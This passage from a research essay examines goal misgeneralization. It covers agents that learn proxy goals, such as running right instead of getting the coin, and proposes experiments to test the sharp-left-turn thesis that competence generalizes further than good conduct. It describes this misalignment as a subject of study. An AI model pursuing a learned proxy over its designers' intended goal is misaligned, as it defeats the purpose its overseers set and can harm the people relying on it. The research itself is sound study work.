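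If no such description works, the errors are probably noise. This would count against the idea that training gives agents proxies, but not against the broader claim that competence generalizes further than good conduct, since the robot would still predict well and judge badly. According to Millidge, an AI that is unsure about an outcome can treat it as bad, so he should expect mostly cautious errors that do little harm.

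For agents without a reward model, researchers have to judge coherence from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tried out their definition of goal misgeneralization in a grid world small enough to list every possible goal. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which reliably went to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a single path and acted randomly elsewhere. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

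Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found evidence against the prediction. They gave language models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues reason that an AI with a wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time, so its error should be mostly bias. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like an industrial accident than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

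But variance and bias can both come from something other than the goal. A robot that always wants red apples can fail differently every day if its planning is erratic, and a robot that always brakes too late makes a consistent mistake even if its goal is right. Dividing errors into bias and variance therefore can't show whether reward errors are coherent. To find that out, a researcher would have to examine the reward model's scores separately from the rest of the agent.

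### More training of the same kind should help transitions more

If more experience of orchards where every red apple is ripe improves the robot's model of how things move but not its model of reward, the gap in accuracy between the two should widen with scale. A researcher could test this by training agents with increasingly large networks and datasets, keeping the proxy intact in all the training data, and testing every agent under the same shifts. The thesis implies that transition errors will shrink faster than reward errors as scale increases, so it would count against the thesis if reward errors shrank at least as fast.

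The researcher should measure how much each model's errors hurt performance when the other model is replaced by the true one. Otherwise an unchanged reward model could seem to get worse only because a better transition model lets the robot reach more unripe fruit.

The comparison is also unfair if the extra data include some of the test conditions. Suppose the larger dataset contains rainy days but still no red, unripe apples. The transition model will improve on wet ground because it has now seen wet ground, so the improvement isn't evidence of extrapolation. In the extra data, wheels should still always grip and red apples should still always be ripe. The thesis then predicts that more driving on dry slopes will teach the robot something general enough about friction to help in the rain, while picking more red apples won't teach it about ripeness. Even a few exceptions can spoil such a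 test. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

A supporter of the opposite thesis should expect reward errors to shrink faster, because larger networks represent their surroundings better and, on Millidge's view, a good representation makes reward easy to learn. For instance, a larger network might learn to represent ripeness itself and base its score on that, even though redness would have fitted the data just as well.

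So far the evidence is indirect. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. When the networks then took steps on their own, increasing their size reduced bias more than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably, which is roughly the reverse of the predicted trend. But the training data contained no proxy that could compete with the correct objective. The researchers worry that if developers specify the wrong objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink towards zero. A misspecified objective is different from a proxy learned from a correct one, but more data of the same kind won't correct either.

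Eisenstein and colleagues' results on reward models are closer to what the thesis implies. As the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, accuracy on a summarization task rose from 65.8% to 71.4%, but models with different pretraining seeds still disagreed about the best outputs.

### Experience after the shift should repair transitions but not reward

To test the self-repair argument, a researcher could let the robot keep learning in the new orchard and repeat the substitution test every few days. If the thesis is right, the transition errors should hurt performance less over time, while the reward errors should hurt it as much as before.

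However, this result is trivial if the researcher withholds the true rewards. No reward model can learn without them, so any agent would show the predicted pattern. A researcher who supplied the rewards but hid the true next states would find the opposite pattern just as reliably, so such experiments show only which labels the researcher supplied.

One way around this is to supply both labels equally rarely. For example, the agent could train on the true next state and the true reward at a random 5% of steps, and on neither at the other steps. If the transition model recovered much faster per label than the reward model, that would support the thesis. If both recovered equally fast, that would count against the idea that a learned proxy resists correction, but only weakly against the thesis, because its defenders mostly worry about what happens once reliable supervision has stopped.

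The researcher could instead let the agent request labels that give the true reward, at a small penalty per request. A crate of red apples meets the goal of a robot that pursues redness, so the thesis implies that the robot will rarely request labels for the apples it misjudges. If it requested labels mainly for those apples, it could detect its reward errors after all, as the opposite thesis predicts. The agent could train several copies of its reward model and request a label where they disagree. This wouldn't catch mistakes that all the copies share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such mistakes in their own groups of reward models.

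### Why the value function has no prediction of its own

A value function combines beliefs with goals, so an error in either model can distort it. The thesis therefore predicts nothing about value errors beyond what it predicts about the two models.

A trained critic can also fail when the reward model and transition model are both sound. Suppose the robot plans 12 steps ahead and uses a critic to score whatever lies beyond. In training, the best trees stood near the gate, so the critic gives a high value to being there. In the new orchard, the trees by the gate are bare. The reward model correctly scores bare trees at zero, and the transition model correctly predicts the way to better ones. But the better trees are 30 steps away, beyond the robot's planning range, so it goes to the gate and waits.

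The robot's failure at the gate is one of capability, so it doesn't support the thesis. The robot appears to want to be at the gate, and one could even call the critic its goal, since editing the critic would send the robot somewhere else. But a longer search, or a critic recomputed from the robot's own two models, would send it to the right trees without any new information about what the grower wants, whereas more computation wouldn't fix a robot that wants red apples.

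### Whether any result could refute the thesis

Soares considers the objection that his view is unfalsifiable and answers that he is only naming in advance some things he wouldn't count as evidence against it. For example, he thinks it isn't much evidence either way if a language model learns to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions.

He also lists what could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model of the sharp left turn. So might AI systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, although he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them. A full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He admits it is inconvenient that, in his view, most of the evidence that could give advance warning is already available, so people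 who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

So Soares's thesis is refutable in principle, but it would be hard to refute with any experiment on a small agent, because it is about what happens beyond some threshold. That is a legitimate kind of claim, but if good behaviour below the threshold is no evidence against it, then goal misgeneralization below the threshold is not direct evidence for it either.

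The premises are easier to test. Yudkowsky's point that the environment corrects false beliefs and Soares's point that many tasks teach the same lessons should hold for small agents. If the five predictions failed repeatedly, the thesis might still be true, but its defenders would have lost their main reasons for believing it.

Both sides could also reinterpret results afterwards. A defender of the thesis can say that capabilities haven't started to generalize far if the transition model fails, or that the shift was too small if the reward model succeeds. If the reward model fails, an opponent can say that judging ripeness is a skill, so this was a capability failure. To prevent this, researchers should agree beforehand on the list of shifts, on what counts as a reward failure, and on how well an agent must do with the true reward to count as competent (for example, at least 90% of the achievable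 return).

The table assumes that they have done so. "Item 22" is Yudkowsky's version of the thesis with the weaker condition.

| Outcome after the shift | The thesis | The opposite thesis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would do well with the true reward but does badly with its own reward model | For | Against |
| The agent does well with both of its own models, even where the proxy misleads | Against | Neutral |
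| The transition model fails and the reward model stays sound | Neutral; against item 22 | For |
| Retrained agents agree about transitions and disagree about reward | For | Against |
| Retrained agents agree about transitions and share the same wrong reward | For, though chance did not decide the goal | Against |
| Retrained agents agree about transitions and share the right reward | Against | Neutral |
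| Transitions are sound, and the reward errors fit one simple goal in every environment | For | Against |
| Transitions are sound, and the reward errors are noise | Against the idea that agents learn proxies; otherwise neutral | Against, if the errors cost much return |
| More training of the same kind shrinks transition errors faster | For | Against |
| More training of the same kind shrinks reward errors faster | Against | For |
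| Only the transition model recovers, and the researcher withheld the true rewards | Neutral | Neutral |
| Only the transition model recovers, with equally frequent labels for both | For | Against |
| Both models recover equally fast, with equally frequent labels for both | Weakly against | Neutral |
| The critic fails and both models are sound | Neutral | Neutral |

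## What experiments on actors and critics found

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization used agents that have an actor and a critic but no transition model or reward model. Researchers can compare the actor with the critic, but must infer the agent's competence from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues ran the original experiments in modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generate endless new levels. They usually trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Then they tested it, without further training, in levels where a feature that had accompanied the reward during training no longer did.

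### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

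An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes pick it up, because the coin often lies along its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent took the coin in 59.13% of them, and a crude policy that only runs or jumps to the right took it in 55.50%. They attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. But Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with one that could not see the coin, and theirs missed the coin a little less often. So the coin may have attracted their agent slightly, though much less than the end of the level did. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

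Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, the smallest change they tried. Higher percentages helped more. They also recorded how often these agents died or got stuck, but only on training levels, so the figures don't show how competent the agents remained on the test levels.

### Corners, colours and keys

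In the first of two maze experiments, a mouse was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, so going to the corner didn't always earn the reward. Agents trained this way kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which suggests that an agent can keep following a proxy even when the proxy sometimes fails during training.

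The other maze experiment used a yellow diagonal line as the goal. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). Neither object had earned a reward in training, so nothing in training determined which choice was right. As Langosco and colleagues say, this is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines and not gems.

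In their keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so a key was nearly always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

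Langosco and colleagues describe this agent as having learned the goal of collecting keys. In training, however, a key nearly always led to an open chest, so a high value for keys correctly forecast later reward. An agent that wanted only to open chests, but still relied on that forecast, would behave the same way. In a planner, one could check whether the reward model itself scores keys highly, but this agent has no reward model.

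Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a grid world where collecting apples increases reward, colliding with monsters reduces it, and a shield destroys the monster that hits it. One agent trained on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

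### Two proxies in one agent

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic and actor separately. They compared the values the critic gave to 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels most affected the value. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but this method did not settle whether the coin had some influence.

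In the training levels, a high value near the end wall was correct because the coin was there. Distance alone would not make the values much lower elsewhere, since with the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a coin 100 steps away is still worth 90% of a coin within reach. The enemies that might kill the agent on the way probably account for more of the difference. So the critic's output combined an estimate of where the coin was, which was out of date, with an estimate of how likely the agent was to survive.

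To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed those values would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept running right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

The actor therefore behaved as if its goal was to move right, whereas the critic favoured being at the wall. They had learned different proxies even though they trained on the same rewards and shared the convolutional network that processed the image.

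The reason may be that there was nothing beyond the wall in training, so no reward or penalty had ever corrected the actor or the critic there. And because the critic is used only to train the actor, a habit of moving right can later take the agent somewhere the critic rates poorly. Perfecting the critic might not give an agent the right goal, because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, the actor could still learn a proxy from a critic that had learned the true value function.

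### Why critics might fail without any proxy

Other research suggests that critics generalize badly for reasons unrelated to goals. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that predicting value takes information that choosing actions does not. In their example, two levels of the Procgen game Ninja open with equivalent scenes, and the best move in both is to go right. An ordinary agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final reward of 10 would be worth 7.9 at the start of the short level and 6.1 at the start of the long one. Nothing relevant in the opening scene reveals which level is longer, so the critic can predict the value only by memorizing an incidental detail, such as the short level's black background, which won't help in a new level.

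Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on 200 to 10,000 levels of two games. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, even though their critics fitted the training returns less well. The researchers then gave the actor and critic separate networks and trained the actor's network to predict each action's *advantage*, which is how much more return the action brings than the agent's usual behaviour. An action can have the same advantage in a short level and a long one. With both changes, the average score on new Procgen levels was 162% of standard PPO's.

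*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that *temporal-difference learning*, the usual way of training value functions, makes a network fit abrupt changes in value early in training and discourages generalization. This method adjusts the value of each state towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained this way generalized less between states than networks trained to improve a policy directly, and even less than untrained networks. Training a new network to copy the finished policy helped with new Procgen levels. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that updating the critic later made the critic less prone to memorization.

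These results could explain a bad critic without assuming a proxy goal, but they don't fit the CoinRun critic very well. If it had memorized its training levels, its mistakes on new ones should have been scattered. Instead, it consistently valued the end of the level and not the coin. CoinRun also gives only one reward per level, whereas Lyle and colleagues' comparison of networks used tasks with frequent rewards.

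The actor and critic share a network, which is a more serious concern. If training the critic affects which image features the network picks out, it could be part of the reason the actor ignores the coin. Repeating the coin experiment with separate networks would show whether it is.

### Telling a goal from a habit

An agent that runs to the end of every level might be pursuing a goal or just following a fixed rule. In a grid world, Langosco and colleagues tried out their definition of goal misgeneralization by comparing these two explanations on paths they had scripted themselves, not paths from trained agents.

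According to the "agent" explanation, a path comes from something that heads for one particular square, with some random moves. Any accessible square may be the goal, and all of them are equally likely beforehand. According to the "device" explanation, the path comes from a rule that chooses each move by looking at what is directly ahead (an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal), again with some random moves. The probability of a path under each explanation is an average over all the possible goals or rules. If the two explanations start with even odds, then

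p(agent | path) = p_agent(path) / (p_agent(path) + p_device(path))

The path to the goal's old location scored 0.9999, because the agent explanation made it about 8 million times more probable than the device explanation did. The path that followed a memorized route and otherwise moved at random scored only 0.0674. The definition therefore gives the right answer in cases where the researchers already knew it. This is a useful check, but it isn't evidence about the CoinRun agent, whose possible goals nobody can list.

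The definition would also count an agent that goes to the old location because it can't recognize the goal in a new one. Shah and colleagues would call that a capability failure, since their definition requires that the agent could still achieve the intended goal with at most a little tuning. Langosco and colleagues didn't tune their CoinRun agent on the test levels, but Armstrong and colleagues did something similar. Their algorithm explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. One bit of human feedback identified the correct candidate. The agent then trained on it for 100,000 steps, a two-thousandth of its original training, and took the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

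The CoinRun agent probably meets Shah and colleagues' requirement, though it is hard to be sure without knowing how often a perfect player would succeed. The result needs independent confirmation because the algorithm is proprietary and Armstrong works for Aligned AI, the company that makes it.

### Which cue an agent picks up

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) re-examined the agent that chose the yellow gem. The game shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it, which made line objects invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Part of the original 89% may therefore be due to what the agent could see.

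Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The researchers attribute this to how images are encoded. Each agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. An agent that relies on the red grid will tend to overlook a green line and go to the gem.

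To check this, they used mazes with black backgrounds and measured each agent's preference between a red line and a green line. That preference accounted for over half of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the gem to a red line (R² = 0.56). But one agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, so it may have learned something about shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually matters *more* than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and most with two goals in succession, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They attribute the importance of shape to convolutional networks, but Langosco and colleagues used convolutional networks too, so that can't be the whole explanation. It seems safest to conclude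 that when training doesn't distinguish between several cues, an agent will come to rely on one or more of them, and that nobody can yet say in general which.

Within their own mazes, though, Brown and Young could predict a good deal. They gave each object a score and assumed that an agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

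The agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second. Brown and Young model this by treating an object's score as the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until the goal's score reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to the cross shape. A red ring then scores 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to the ring shape. The agent now scores the red ring at 1 and the red cross at 1.25, so it prefers its first goal to its second.

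The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order matters less than the example suggests. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, which is a weakness because seeds mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments.

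Like the experiments on language models, these results suggest that training shapes an agent's goals but does not favour the goals its designers want.

### How much contrary experience it takes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that preventing goal misgeneralization often takes more than Langosco and colleagues' 2% result could suggest. The researchers rebuilt the cheese maze and the keys-and-chests game, and varied the share of training levels in which following the proxy led the agent away from the true goal. With ordinary training, agents kept following the proxy until that share was about 10%. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that followed the proxy still scored highly on it in the test levels, which shows that they had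 stayed competent.

Training on a few levels where the proxy fails may not be enough to remove it. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the proxy fails in 1% of levels. An agent that always follows the proxy then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training only gets within 0.01 of that best average, the agent may never stop following the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A program that keeps searching for high-regret levels will therefore give the mouse more and more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralize badly on any mixture of the levels considered.

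The results depended on how well the program estimated regret. The strongest version had access to the best possible return for each level, and it worked even when only 1 level in 100,000 exposed the proxy. A version that had to estimate the best return from past attempts did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. All versions need a correct reward in the unusual levels, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that designers can supply one for the cases that worry the two of them.

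In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) changed the reward instead of the training levels. They let a partly trained mouse run through mazes with cheese in random places and asked GPT-4 which of two runs was better. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for the last third of the mouse's training, back in the original mazes. The mouse then did better at test for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region, but no better when the cheese had always been in the corner during training. That makes sense, because even a perfect reward model can't correct an actor that never encounters a case where the two goals differ, and this mouse was still practising only in mazes with the cheese in the corner.

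### How the findings score on the five predictions

The five predictions are about planners, so findings on actors and critics can support or undermine them only by analogy. Richens and colleagues' method of recovering transition probabilities from behaviour doesn't help, because it needs an agent that accepts new goals as inputs. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* accepts that the division between capability failures and goal failures describes behaviour, but argues that one improvement can reduce both kinds of failure. An agent that is better at judging which targets it can reach will fail less often at good targets and choose fewer bad ones.

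| Prediction | Closest evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward errors cost more than transition errors as the shift grows | Agents moved skilfully but missed the coin or the cheese | Weakly for |
| Retrained agents agree about transitions and disagree about reward | Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents mostly stayed competent but differed in what they preferred | For, unless the differences are in perception |
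| Reward errors amount to another goal | Brown and Young's agents made consistent choices between unfamiliar objects | For |
| More training of the same kind helps transitions more | None that kept the proxy intact | Untested |
| Experience after the shift repairs transitions but not reward | Agents changed course when they received true rewards or a little feedback | Neutral |

Support for the first prediction is weak because nobody replaced a component or applied a random selection of shifts. The researchers chose changes that would separate a goal from its proxy, and they barely changed the physics of the games. Only the passable wall changed what the agent's movements did. An agent that had learned the transitions badly could still have passed most of these tests, as long as its usual movements worked.

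On the second prediction, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied with the random seed, unlike those of Langosco and colleagues, which suggests that chance can affect which goal an agent learns. But if an agent overlooks a green line because it relies on the red grid, one could reasonably say it has a defect of vision rather than a different goal.

For the fourth prediction, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for much longer in the game with the dish, which made the agents slightly more robust. But some of the training levels separated the dish from the cheese, so the longer training also included more of the examples that a test of the prediction must leave out.

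Armstrong and colleagues' experiment bears on the fifth prediction. Only a single bit of feedback was needed to redirect the agent, which counts somewhat against the idea that a learned proxy resists correction. But that bit had to come from a person. Without it, an agent that pursued the average of the two candidate reward functions took the coin in 65.42% of levels, so this cautious approach achieved about half of the improvement.

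Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept learning and receiving true rewards throughout. It earned them by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. As it became more skilful, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward fell almost to zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. It could learn this only because a few trees always grew back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not learn from any later reward.

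## What experiments on learned world models found

An agent with a world model makes predictions that researchers can check, unlike the agents in the coin and maze experiments. Researchers can also keep the agent's transition model and change its goal, which is a good way to test Soares's picture of the goal as a free parameter. If competence is separate from the goal, the transition model should work about as well for a new goal as for the old one.

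### Old world models, new goals

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) made this change in four simulated tasks. An agent moves between two rooms (TwoRoom), pushes a block to a target position (Push-T), carries a peg to a slot (Insert-Peg) or moves a cube with a gripper (Cube). The world models learned only from recordings of experts doing these tasks. The researchers then tested the models on eight new goals, such as moving around in Push-T while avoiding the block (Avoid-T).

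The physics stayed the same, and every individual position, angle and action in the new tasks fell within the range of the training data, but the combinations were rare. In the Push-T recordings, for example, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, whereas Avoid-T requires other movements from the same places.

These world models have no reward model. The planner receives the goal as a target state, tries 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds, and ranks them by how close their predicted final state is to the target. In the notation of the substitution test, this setup roughly corresponds to J(P̂, r), the return with a learned transition model and the true reward.

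Nam and colleagues also wanted to separate prediction errors from perception errors, so they trained five world models on images and three simpler predictors that received the true positions and angles from the simulator. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes. The "true state" column averages the three simpler predictors, and the last two columns show two of the image-based models.

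| Task | What it involves | True state | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Training task | 99.8 | 89.3 | 100 |
| TR-Route | Free movement | 100 | 80.7 | 100 |
| Push-T | Training task | 91.3 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Avoid-T | Free movement | 99.6 | 27.3 | 85.3 |
| Stack-T | Handling an object | 64.0 | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| Push-T Antigoal | Handling an object | 79.3 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
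| Insert-Peg | Training task | 72.2 | 26.7 | 70.0 |
| Avoid-Peg | Free movement | 87.3 | 28.0 | 74.0 |
| Extract-Peg | Handling an object | 20.4 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| Cube | Training task | 25.3 | 30.7 | 72.7 |
| Cube-Hop | Free movement | 77.3 | 7.3 | 75.3 |
| Cube-Diagonal | Handling an object | 16.2 | 27.3 | 52.0 |

With the true state supplied, the success rate held steady or rose on all four goals that involved only free movement, but fell on all four that required the agent to handle an object. The steepest drop was from 72% to 20%, when the task changed from inserting a peg to extracting one. Neither faulty perception nor a wrong goal can explain these drops, because the planner had the true state and the right goal.

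The transition models may not explain all of the loss. Nam and colleagues didn't run the planner with the true simulator, so their experiment doesn't rule out that extracting a peg is harder for this planner than inserting one. But nearly every predictor's errors also rose sharply on these four goals, which suggests that the transition models were at least partly responsible.

Those increases can be misleading because they are relative to the original error. One predictor's error on Cube-Diagonal was 940 times its error on the ordinary cube task, but it rose only from 0.000056 to about 0.05. Another predictor's error was already about 0.05 on the ordinary task and was slightly lower on Cube-Diagonal. Both predictors succeeded in 18.67% of Cube-Diagonal episodes.

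On Cube-Hop, the first predictor's error rose 14-fold, yet its success rate rose from 30% to 95%. Nam and colleagues point out that when an agent can move freely, many paths lead to the goal, so a plan can work even if the prediction is somewhat off. Fewer plans work when the agent has to handle an object, so the same error is more likely to make a plan fail.

Two image-based models did much worse on Avoid-T, even though predictors given the true state almost never failed there. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85% to 27%, and DINO-WM's fell from 74% to 11% despite its large pretrained encoder. Familiar positions in unfamiliar combinations can produce unfamiliar images, so the encoder faces its own distribution shift. The Sensorimotor World Model learns to infer which action the agent took between two observations. Its success rate did not fall on Avoid-T, but it fell by more than half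 on Stack-T.

In TwoRoom, the new goal produced no new kinds of image, and prediction errors mostly fell, but three of the five image-based models planned less successfully. DriftWorld, which predicts future images directly, had about 1% of its former short-range error, yet its success rate fell from 90% to 73%. Its planner scored plans by how closely the predicted image matched the target image, which may be a poor measure of the agent's distance from its target.

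A similar problem may explain why the predictors given the true state did so much worse on the cube task than the Sensorimotor World Model. Their planner measured distance to the target over all 15 state variables, including the gripper's velocity and the cube's orientation, but success depended only on the gripper's position and angle and the cube's position. The planner may therefore have sacrificed some accuracy on these to get closer to the target on variables that didn't affect success. If so, part of the shortfall in an experiment on transition models came from a slightly wrong hand-written objective.

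### When a transition model learns a proxy

Nam and colleagues suggest a reason why expert recordings can produce poor transition models. Such a model should predict the next state from the current state and the action. But if the expert nearly always takes the same action in a given state, the model can predict the next state well without using the action at all. It may then learn

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

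where T gives the true probability of each next state and π the expert's probability of each action. This describes where the expert usually ends up from state s, not where a particular action leads.

Suppose that in every recording the apple robot drives straight to the nearest tree. A model that predicts "closer to the tree" whatever the wheels do will have almost no error on these recordings. When the planner evaluates turning away from the tree, the model will still predict that the robot gets closer.

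To look for this effect, the researchers held the state fixed, gave LeWorldModel nine different actions, and measured how much its internal representation changed. The representation changed less where the experts had behaved most uniformly, such as during the approach to the block. This evidence is only suggestive, because a small change doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong.

If the effect is real, it resembles the case of the robot whose wheels had never slipped. In both, training leaves a false belief uncorrected because the data never contradict it. Here the belief also rests on a proxy, since driving habits stand in for the effect of the wheels as redness stands in for ripeness. Proxies can therefore be a problem for beliefs as well as goals.

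Soares's idea that many tasks teach the same lessons still has something to it. Nam and colleagues show mathematically when a transition model can handle new combinations. Suppose that the next value of each part of the state depends on only a few inputs, that the model has correctly identified this dependence, and that those few inputs occurred together in training. Then even if the state as a whole is new, the total error is at most

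√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

where ε₁ to ε_K are the model's largest errors on the separate parts, within the training data. If a robot's position had an error of at most 0.03 and its crate's contents an error of at most 0.04, the combined error would be at most 0.05.

For example, the apple robot's movement depends on the wheels and the ground but not on the colour of the fruit, so it can drive past green apples as accurately as past red ones. But when it pushes a branch, the result depends on the branch's angle and stiffness and on where the gripper touches it, and training is less likely to have covered the right combination. This would explain the pattern in the table, though the theorem assumes the model has learned the correct dependences, which expert recordings may not be enough to teach.

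### Plans that the agent would not normally make

An agent's planner can go beyond the training data without a new goal, by considering actions that the agent rarely takes. Janner and colleagues (2019) studied a transition model that predicts the state of the environment, and found that its prediction error grows as behaviour departs from that in the training data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same for MuZero, whose internal states need not describe the environment.

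He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Because they couldn't compare MuZero's internal states with true ones, they compared the rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards that those actions really brought:

error = | Σₖ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₜ₊ₖ |

For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short action sequences and grew with sequence length. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. In all three games, the error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

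They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate when evaluating the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits what planning can achieve, because a planner won't find a better strategy unless its model predicts that the strategy is better.

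To see how much the errors mattered, He and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true game and ran the same search. In both versions, they used random simulated play to estimate the value of positions at the end of the search, so that a good value network couldn't hide the model's errors. They also varied the guidance from MuZero's policy network, which normally directs the search towards moves the agent already favours.

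Without that guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with the true game. With guidance, it improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true game did. In Breakout it didn't beat the policy network.

He et al. conclude that the policy network both speeds up the search and steers it towards moves that the model predicts accurately. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the model made smaller errors on the plans the search considered when the policy network guided the search.

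One therefore probably can't give MuZero a new goal and keep its competence, though this might work with PlaNet. MuZero's policy network would still favour moves that served the old goal. Without that network, the search would depend on the model's predictions for unfamiliar moves, which are its least accurate. AlphaZero wouldn't have these prediction errors because its simulator is perfect.

The experiment can't separate errors in MuZero's predicted transitions from errors in its predicted rewards, because replacing the model with the true game corrected both at once. If the model predicts too little reward after an unusual move, the error could be in where the move leads or in the reward received there. MuZero also isn't trained to predict observations, and He and colleagues suggest that models trained to do so might generalize better when data are scarce, because they have more to learn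 from. Some of the weakness may therefore be specific to MuZero's training signal.

Unfamiliar actions aren't the only reason such a model can go wrong. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that it can happen even when the training data cover every state and action. They study losses like MuZero's, which compare the value of a predicted state with a value based on what really followed. If the model is stochastic, meaning that it draws its prediction at random from several possible next states, the simplest of these losses is on average

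(error in the average predicted value)² + variance of the predicted values

apart from a term that the model can't affect.

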